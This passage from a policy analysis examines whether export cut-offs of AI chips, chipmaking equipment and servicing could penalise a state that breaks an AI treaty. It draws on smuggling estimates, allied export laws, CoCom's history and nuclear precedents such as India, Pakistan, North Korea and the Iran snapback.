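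Z.AI's delay is harder to interpret. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but American companies' new safeguards against distillation slowed the work before the compute rule took effect. The rule may now push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size. The Business Times treats chip controls and the crackdown on distillation as one threat to Chinese developers, and their effects on Z.AI are hard to separate.

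The controls probably left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have bought, and at a higher price. How many months this delayed them is unknown. The controls arrived in stages, and each stage until 2025 left a legal substitute on sale. Chinese firms often had time to prepare, as when they stockpiled foreign memory in late 2024. The US government also reversed some restrictions before they could have much effect. All of this would make the measured effect smaller than that of a consistent ban. But distillation safeguards, weaker software and mistakes in training can also slow a developer down, so not every delay is due to chips.

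### Whether a sudden and complete cut-off would do better

A complete cut-off would work much better against licensed sales and rented compute. Together these came to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two-thirds of what reached Chinese developers after October 2022 if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right. Governments can end licensed sales by refusing licences. They could end most rented access within days if providers already knew which accounts belonged to the violator's companies, and the records the November 2026 rule requires should make those accounts easier to identify. The rule's 90-day grace period would be far too long if the violator were attempting a breakout.

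Smuggling would probably continue, and even a small flow makes a large difference over time. If the world's stock of AI chips grew in 2025 at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured, it grew by about 12 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents into China that year, or about 4 percent of this growth (range 1.5 to 10 percent).

The table uses the earlier model, in which the violator starts with 10 percent of the coalition's compute and the coalition's compute doubles every nine months. The violator now also receives smuggled chips equal to a fixed share of the coalition's growth.

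| Smuggled share of new compute | Violator's relative compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1.5% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 8.7% | 8.6% |

The violator's position keeps getting worse if there is no smuggling, but smuggling makes the decline level off. At the central estimate of smuggling, the violator would have about nine times as much compute after three years as it would under a perfect cut-off, though still less than 4 percent of the coalition's compute. At the top of the range, the penalty would barely change the violator's position.

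The model assumes that smugglers keep taking the same share of a growing supply. They might take more, because a ban on every other source would raise the price of smuggled chips. CNAS wrote in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs seemed to do most of the Chinese smuggling, and it expected better-organised networks as AI became more important to the state. A government under a complete cut-off would have strong reason to run such a network itself.

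Fewer chips might also get through, because smugglers depend on lawful exports to other countries and supplier states could limit those exports. Megaspeed alone is missing as many chips as the abandoned diffusion framework would have let a middle-group country import in three years. Caps like the framework's would slow smuggling, but they would also restrict sales to customers in countries that had not broken the treaty.

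If a violator needs only a fixed amount of compute, the absolute number of chips that get through matters. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would bring in another 100,000 H100-equivalents about every 11 weeks. If a state could gather them in one place, it would soon have a second cluster able to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in four months.

Making the cut-off sudden would also help the supplier states less than one might expect. Chinese companies had to guess when Washington would tighten its rules, but a government that is secretly breaking a treaty knows that a cut-off may come and has some control over when. It can set up front companies, rent compute under other names and stockpile chips before it gives anyone a reason to act.

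## Whether suppliers would keep a cut-off going

A chip cut-off takes a year or two to do serious damage, and a ban on chipmaking equipment takes longer. Once the treaty had collapsed, it would not oblige the supplier states to keep blocking exports for that long. They would need laws that allowed them to block exports, and governments willing to use those laws while their companies lost sales and the violator retaliated.

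### Export laws without a treaty

US export controls could survive the end of an AI treaty, since they have never depended on one and have already survived the loss of their own statute. That law expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going for 17 years, mainly under emergency powers, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the president broad power to restrict exports and has no expiry date.

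The other supplier states' export laws would also stay in force, but they are weaker. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a CSIS report, distinguishes four kinds of export control. List-based controls require a licence for particular types of goods. End-user controls restrict sales to named buyers, and end-use controls restrict sales for particular purposes. Services controls cover work such as repairs, even when the goods are unrestricted. The United States uses all four and can apply them to a whole country. Its allies can add goods to their own lists, but most have few other powers that would be useful in a cut-off.

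A penalty has to single out one country. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany can do that only through sanctions, and European Union sanctions need the agreement of every member government, so one government friendly to the violator could block them. The Dutch could do it more simply, by refusing every export licence application for the violator and approving the rest. They call their policy "country-neutral" because anyone exporting a listed machine needs a licence wherever it is going, but officials consider the destination when they decide.

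| Government | Power to control goods on its own initiative | Record by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, for public security or human rights | Licences for EUV and some DUV machines |
| Japan | Yes, to protect international peace and security | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from 2023, with more planned |
| South Korea | Since August 2024, possibly alongside a small group of other states | No controls of its own on advanced chip technology beyond the international lists |
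| Taiwan | Yes, through its own lists | Restrictions on China in 12 categories related to making wafers |

Servicing is the weakest point in these laws. Allies' controls on services apply mainly to work connected with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the United States told its citizens that helping China to make advanced chips could count as such work, but no ally has accepted that reading. The Dutch government can require licences for spare parts it has listed, but it might struggle to forbid an ASML engineer from repairing a machine with parts already in China. A secret training run for a dangerous model would give the government a better argument for forbidding repairs, because such a model is easier to compare to a weapon than a chip factory is.

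The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing international forum in which 42 states agree on lists of sensitive goods, would be little help. It works by consensus, includes Russia and can take three years to add an item. Its members also agreed in its founding document that it would not be directed against any state. The suppliers would have to act separately or form a smaller group.

Suppliers that act separately take time to match each other's controls. The United States announced its chip controls in October 2022, but the matching Japanese controls took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile chipmaking equipment. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A delay of nine to eleven months would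 be longer than many breakouts.

### American rules for foreign companies

Washington can avoid some of this delay by regulating its allies' companies itself. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, requires a foreign seller of goods made with American technology to get an American licence before shipping them to a restricted buyer, even if the goods go straight from Taiwan to China.

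TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American export controls, although Taiwan had imposed no such ban. Huawei had to leave whole lines of business, and Allen and Goldston report that its revenue fell 23 percent between 2019 and 2021. American officials have since extended the controls several times. The December 2024 version covers South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as chipmaking machines, because the US government judged that South Korea had no equivalent controls.

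In principle, the United States could therefore impose most of a cut-off alone. A foreign company that ignored the rule could face fines, asset seizures and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* ASML could hardly do without that technology, since its light sources come from California.

Using the rule gives foreign companies a reason to stop buying American parts. Lind and Mastanduno give the example of satellites. American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, after similar restrictions led foreign manufacturers to design products without American components. Chipmakers would find it much harder to do without American parts, but a ten-year penalty would give them time to try.

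No ally has a comparable rule. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production of those chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, and the controls lost much of their effect. If the United States lost interest in a cut-off, the other suppliers could still restrict exports from their own territory, but they could not stop their companies from supplying the violator from other countries. The cut-off therefore depends on the United States more than on any other supplier.

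### What happened in CoCom

The best historical evidence on whether suppliers keep restricting exports together comes from CoCom, the Cold War committee that O'Keefe took as a model. The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. It remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement" and never became a treaty, because some governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against Soviet trade.

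Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, and their decisions applied to all members. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception if it could show that the item no longer had military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. This arrangement lasted 45 years, so suppliers can coordinate a ban for a long time without a treaty.

It is much less clear how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had shrunk to four to six a decade later. The two estimates for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, and neither isolates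 the effect of the controls. The economist Philip Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, but Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy, which obtained much Western technology and used it badly.

China is much better at using foreign technology, so the same controls would probably delay it less. But even a two-year delay would be valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI.

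CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a short list of military goods. When relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, requests for exceptions rose into the thousands each year, many of them from the United States. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other governments did too.

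Some companies sold restricted technology without asking permission. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union the computer-controlled milling machines and related technology needed to make them. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but agreed after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment.

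The most serious split was between governments. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies that were helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, and the Soviet Union hardly suffered. A rule that one country applies to another country's companies may have little effect if their own government orders them to disobey it.

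CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and they no longer had a common adversary. They replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which each member decides for itself what to export.

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that controls on a few goods tend to spread to many, determined buyers find ways around them, and the resulting quarrels damage alliances. They expect all three problems to be worse with China. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, but the Netherlands and Germany face no comparable military threat from China. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. American officials also now negotiate with one government at a time instead of in a committee.

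Their argument is strongest against controls meant to hold back a rival indefinitely. A penalty for breaking a treaty could have a narrower purpose and cover fewer goods. A ban on AI chips, HBM and packaging would disrupt little other trade, much as CoCom's short list did in the 1960s. Adding equipment and servicing would make the ban much more like the controls that allies are resisting now.

### The quarrel over machines and repairs

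The Dutch have usually given way to American pressure eventually. In 2019 American officials persuaded them to restrict exports of EUV machines by showing them classified intelligence. The Dutch criticised the 2022 American controls, adopted similar ones in 2023 and have since tightened them several times. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress". The second Trump administration then asked the Dutch and the Japanese to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in China, which would make ASML break its contracts.

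Some members of Congress want to put more pressure on the allies. They introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, the bill would ban exports of DUV machines to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip firms. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

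A version proposed in June for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has several features that would be useful in a cut-off. It would give allies 240 days to adopt the controls and let the administration extend the deadline once by up to 60 days. It would also require licences for servicing machines in important chip factories. If an ally adopted the controls and later weakened them, the United States would have to restore its own within 60 days of determining this, so a supplier could not quietly let its part of the cut-off lapse.

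But this version would expire after five years. It names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and allows the Secretary of State to add countries only from an existing group that the United States treats much like countries under arms embargoes. It would not cover a violator outside that group. It also exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, so Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there could keep receiving machines.

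The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that it went "way too far" and that his country would "not simply be told what to do" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said that if Congress passed it, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it. This is milder than the response in 1982, when European governments told their companies to defy Washington. Xinhua reported that the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" but offered closer coordination. These governments object to the method and the cost, but they have not ruled out restricting exports to China.

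The MATCH Act's future is uncertain. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill for the first time. Senator Ruben Gallego then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) adds that Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. That is a lot of revenue for the Netherlands to give up, but ASML could survive without it.

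### What China can withhold in return

China refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chip and weapons makers need. They include gallium and germanium, which go into some specialised chips and optical parts, and the rare earth metals, which go into strong magnets. In 2024 China generally prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite exports. Lind and Mastanduno describe these bans as retaliation for American export controls.

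This pressure appears to have worked on the United States, the most powerful supplier state, in 2025. By August the Trump administration had lifted its bans on the H20 and on chip design software, within about four months of imposing them. It reportedly did so in exchange for China easing its controls on critical minerals. The two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, and Nvidia was lobbying to sell the H20, so minerals may not have been the only reason.

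A cut-off that short would achieve little. In the earlier nine-month model, the violator's relative compute would fall only from 10 to about 7 percent in four months, and it could then buy chips again. A mineral ban can hurt sooner, since a factory may run out of a material within months. The suppliers might therefore be hurt first, unless they had stockpiled minerals beforehand.

China has kept this threat available. It suspended the 2024 ban for a year in November 2025, and a year later it extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who calls the extension a sign of goodwill. The short extension also gives Washington a reason to avoid new restrictions before the end of January. China never suspended the ban on sales to American military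 users. The extension does not cover rare earths, which are subject to separate rules.

American allies have more to fear, because they trade more with China and have less to threaten it with. China has warned South Korea that it could lose access to Chinese rare earths if it exports equipment containing them to American military contractors. About 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports went to customers in China in 2022, although that includes parts for foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Samsung and SK Hynix have invested more than $20 billion in plants in China, which Beijing could obstruct. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese companies and other organisations on an export watch list, officially in response to Japan's military build-up.

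China also has better legal tools for retaliation than most American allies have for a cut-off. It has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020 and can now restrict exports to named companies and apply some of its rules abroad. When the US Congress moved to include three chip measures in the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

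Most other violators could not retaliate on this scale. A small country that imports all its chips sells little that the Netherlands or South Korea could not buy elsewhere, so suppliers would find it much easier to keep refusing to supply it.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan's leaders have argued that this helps protect the island. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called the industry a "silicon shield". TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that because the company supplies so much of the world, "maybe somebody will refrain from attacking". The argument depends partly on China needing Taiwan's chips too. A complete cut-off would end China's supply, so China would have less to lose from a war that destroyed the factories.

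China could even gain something from the destruction of TSMC's factories. A violator falls behind mainly because the coalition keeps adding compute, and closing the factories by attack or blockade would come closer to stopping that growth than anything else China could do. China would not need to capture them intact, and doing so would be of limited use because ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely.

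China would probably not invade Taiwan just to slow down American AI, because it would risk fighting the United States, losing much of its foreign trade and failing to take the island. That motive could matter more in a crisis that had begun for other reasons, especially if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals. They might then see a blockade as a way to delay this without invading.

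Existing controls are weak evidence that the danger is small. China has not attacked since Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and broader chip controls began in 2022, but Chinese companies could still smuggle chips, rent compute abroad and legally buy weaker chips. A cut-off that blocked all three would put more pressure on China.

TSMC's new plants in Arizona could make China either less or more likely to act against Taiwan. The more chips the coalition can make outside Taiwan, the less China gains by stopping production there. But if American companies needed Taiwan less, Beijing might think the United States less likely to defend it. Taiwan's government already worries about antagonising China and being drawn into a war, and it would have to consider all of this before joining a cut-off.

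### Common cause or separate deals

A proven treaty violation might unite the suppliers in a way that trade rivalry with China has not. The allies mainly complain that they bear much of the cost of American controls that help the United States stay ahead. But a secret programme to build dangerous AI could threaten the Netherlands and South Korea as directly as the United States. Lind and Mastanduno think cooperation was easier in the Cold War partly because most members felt the same threat, and such a programme could restore that condition.

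Governments can change their minds quickly about sanctions, as some did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. South Korea had stayed out of sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but it joined them in March 2022. European Union sanctions require unanimity, and the member states agreed to what the European Commission called an "unprecedented and rapid expansion" of them. A scandal can also lead a supplier to strengthen its own controls, as when Japan rewrote its export law after the Toshiba affair.

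But Russia was a much smaller market than China, and everyone could see the invasion. The only evidence of a secret training run might be intelligence reports, seized records or a defector's testimony. With no treaty agency left to judge this evidence, the United States might be both the accuser and the country that gained most from a ban on sales to China. The classified briefing that persuaded the Dutch in 2019 suggests intelligence can convince one friendly government. Convincing several would be harder, because each would have to justify large losses to its voters without publishing the evidence.

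The violator would also benefit from negotiating with the suppliers one at a time. It could offer South Korea secure access to rare earths, promise ASML large orders or ease a mineral ban for the United States. Each supplier would find its offer more attractive while the others refused, because a supplier that sells alone faces no competition and can charge more. CoCom's history suggests that one such deal would lead to more. Toshiba sold its milling machines after French companies had sold theirs, and allies asked for more exceptions after Washington did.

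How much a single defection matters depends on what the violator lacks. A country that imports finished AI chips would gain little if the Netherlands resumed sales of ASML's machines, because it would have no factories to use them in. For China, a single supplier of the missing part could be enough. SMIC can probably make several times as many processors as Huawei has memory for, so if South Korea alone resumed sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could greatly increase its output. Where suppliers compete, one defector can replace the rest, so an American ban on etching machines achieves much less if Tokyo Electron sells its own.

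The foreign direct product rule is supposed to prevent this by making Japan and South Korea's choices matter less, but it works only as long as the United States enforces it. Recent American policy gives little assurance that it will. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) notes that from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, the United States increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool instead of mainly for national security. In the same period, the US government published its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, and then paused it.

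The suppliers would probably join a cut-off after a clear violation but later disagree about continuing it. Within three years of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States and its allies were openly at odds over the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. A ban on new AI chips could have much of its effect in that time, and it mainly needs the United States and Taiwan. A ban on equipment and servicing against China also needs the Netherlands and Japan, for longer and with more of their revenue at stake, so it is the part of the penalty most likely to fail because an ally pulls out. The United States could also end the chip ban itself, as it did with the H20 in 2025, if China offered it something it wanted more.

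## How the nuclear case differs

Governments have withheld nuclear supplies as a penalty since the 1970s, and Belfield and O'Keefe both borrowed from nuclear institutions when they proposed conditions on access to AI chips. India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite the penalties, and Iran has come close. But a bomb and an AI model need different supplies, and some of the differences would help chip suppliers.

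### Bombs and AI models

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments agree on rules for nuclear exports, has far more companies to watch than the chip suppliers would. Its lists include dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. By a count that Belfield cites, each of these goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

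The more companies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse a violator's orders. Suppose each company has a 95 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all refuse is 86 percent with three companies, 74 percent with six and only 5 percent with 59. In practice the companies' decisions are linked, because one government can bind every firm on its territory, but a buyer still needs only one willing seller.

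The chip suppliers' advantage may not last. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. The figure deserves some caution, because they say an AI model largely wrote that part of their article.

The amount of material that a violator needs also differs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a state could make a bomb from about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or from 8 kilograms of plutonium. A handful of bombs can deter a much stronger country, so a state with enough material for them can do without more. A state competing in AI has no similar point at which it can stop acquiring chips. Belfield expects that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents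 and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A ban on further supplies therefore hurts a state that wants to keep up in AI much more than one that already has enough uranium for a few bombs.

A state that wants only one dangerous model is more like a bomb-maker. But physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model is unknown and keeps falling. Inspectors know what a state could do with 25 kilograms of missing uranium-235, but they would be less sure about 10,000 missing chips.

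Nuclear material also stays useful for much longer than AI chips. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of 700 million. Many modern warheads contain tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years and must be replenished, but simpler bombs work without it. A supply ban therefore does little to an existing arsenal, while a stock of AI chips loses most of its competitive value within two years. Chips are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than the uranium itself. Centrifuges break down and need replacing, but the uranium stays enriched, just as a trained model keeps its abilities after the chips that trained it have failed.

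A violator could keep an AI model, like a bomb, after its suppliers had stopped selling to it. Unlike a stored bomb, though, a model is useful only when it is running. Each extra bomb also takes more uranium or plutonium, while a model is a computer file that a violator could copy and send to a friendly country to run there. To limit the model's use, suppliers might have to monitor that country's chips as well.

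### Three countries that built the bomb

The main penalties on all four countries came after their weapons programmes had begun.

| Country | Nuclear tests | Main penalties | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1974, 1998 | Canadian cut-off after the 1974 test; suppliers' trade ban from 1992 | The suppliers exempted India in 2008 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | American aid cut-offs in 1979 and 1990; suppliers' trade ban from 1992 | Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2001; the trade ban remains |
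| North Korea | Six, from 2006 to 2017 | UN sanctions from 2006 | In force, but UN monitoring ended in 2024 |
| Iran | None | UN sanctions from 2006 | Lifted in 2016; restored in 2025, though Russia and China deny it |

India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Dodge and Hochberg argue that civilian nuclear aid in the Atoms for Peace era sometimes ended up helping weapons programmes, and India is the clearest example. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the test. In 1978 the US Congress banned sales of reactor fuel to countries that did not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. France agreed in 1982 to fuel India's American-built power plant at Tarapur instead.

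The group as a whole adopted a similar rule only in 1992, making such inspections, called full-scope safeguards, a condition of nuclear trade with every country except the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. This effectively cut off India, Pakistan and Israel, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (2008).

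India tested five more devices in May 1998. The United States stopped aid, loans and military sales, but it began to waive these sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001. The nuclear trade ban ended in September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an exemption for India after discussing an American draft, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The group decides by consensus, and the peace organisation WILPF accused Washington of strong-arming six governments that had objected. The exemption did not directly mention future Indian tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008), so it set no explicit penalty for another one. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, welcomed the end of what he called the "technology denial regime" in his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear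 Suppliers Group* (2008).

These restrictions seem to have hurt India's electricity supply more than its weapons. By the mid-2000s its power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium, but bombs need much less uranium than power stations do. A country cut off from AI chips could end up in a similar position, with enough compute to train a forbidden model but too little to run it widely. The 24 years between India's tests are weak evidence that the penalties worked, because its governments also had diplomatic and domestic reasons to wait.

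Pakistan evaded the suppliers' export controls by buying parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, returned home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. European companies then sold Pakistan many components, often legally, because export lists covered complete centrifuges but not all their parts. The United States cut off aid in 1979 and restored it two years later, when it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after those forces had left, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb.

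Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and European authorities intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. The penalties had not stopped Pakistan from building enrichment plants or Khan from selling the technology. A country that broke an AI treaty could help others much faster, because they would need only a copy of a trained model and enough chips to run it. Khan's customers had to build and run thousands of delicate centrifuges.

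North Korea is the closest nuclear example of a violator that leaves a treaty and keeps what it lawfully held. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. In late 2002 American officials said North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, and the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments promised in the agreement. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and extracted the plutonium. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

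The UN Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days after that test, almost four years after North Korea had announced its exit. The harshest measures, which banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports, came in 2016 and 2017, when it already had an arsenal. Even these depended on China, which accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's trade. UN experts monitored the sanctions until Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in March 2024. Their last report had described several Russian violations, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026).

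A chip cut-off would need to start much sooner, because a government that expelled inspectors from its data centres could start a forbidden training run within days.

### Iran and the snapback

Iran's case includes the nearest precedent for a penalty designed to survive the breakdown of an agreement. In 2006 the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Council agreed in resolution 2231 to lift the sanctions. They ended on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first required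 steps, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's practice.

The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally this would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto, so the negotiators made the sanctions' return the default. Under the procedure UN News (2025) describes, any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto", because any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would have kept them off.

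This power was to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, when the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. The procedure took up to 30 days, so a government had to start it by 18 September to be sure of completing it in time.

Leaving the agreement weakened the United States' claim to use the snapback. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the agreed limits. In 2020 the United States tried unsuccessfully to restore UN sanctions through the snapback, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected this argument, as Iran's foreign minister later recalled in a letter quoted by Iran International.

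Britain, France and Germany, which had remained in the agreement, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The three governments said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed. FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025) reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay failed by the same margin a week later.

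The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, restrictions on ballistic missile work, asset freezes and travel bans, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Russia, China and Iran say that the snapback never took effect and that the sanctions ended for good when resolution 2231 expired. Sedehi sets out their three main arguments.

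They say the Europeans acted in bad faith, because Iran had signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. They also say the Europeans skipped a required step. Under the 2015 agreement, complaints were to go through a joint commission, with further review by ministers or advisers, before anyone went to the Security Council. The Europeans began this process in 2020, but the commission never met. The Europeans had used the same argument against Iran, saying it could not reduce its compliance without first completing the process.

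The remaining argument is that the Europeans could not enforce the agreement because they had broken it too, by failing to provide the trade and finance Iran was promised. Sedehi considers this argument less secure as a strict legal rule, since the International Court of Justice has treated such claims cautiously, and suggests basing it on reciprocity and good faith instead.

On the other side, the paragraph of the resolution that creates the snapback mentions only the notification and the 30 days. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored, but no court has settled the matter. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Eleven members voted in favor, and Russia and China voted against.

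Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they can obstruct enforcement. The committee that administers the sanctions works by consensus, so any member can stop it from listing a new company or taking up a reported violation. A panel of experts was supposed to investigate breaches, but the Council's members never approved the people proposed for it. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one Western and Asian governments set up for North Korea.

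The restored sanctions have not made Iran let inspectors back into its most important nuclear sites, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the stockpile since. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of further attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

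A second war began in late February 2026, and in June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement to end it. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. The follow-up talks stalled.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. The same step led to sanctions in 2006, but according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China opposed the report.

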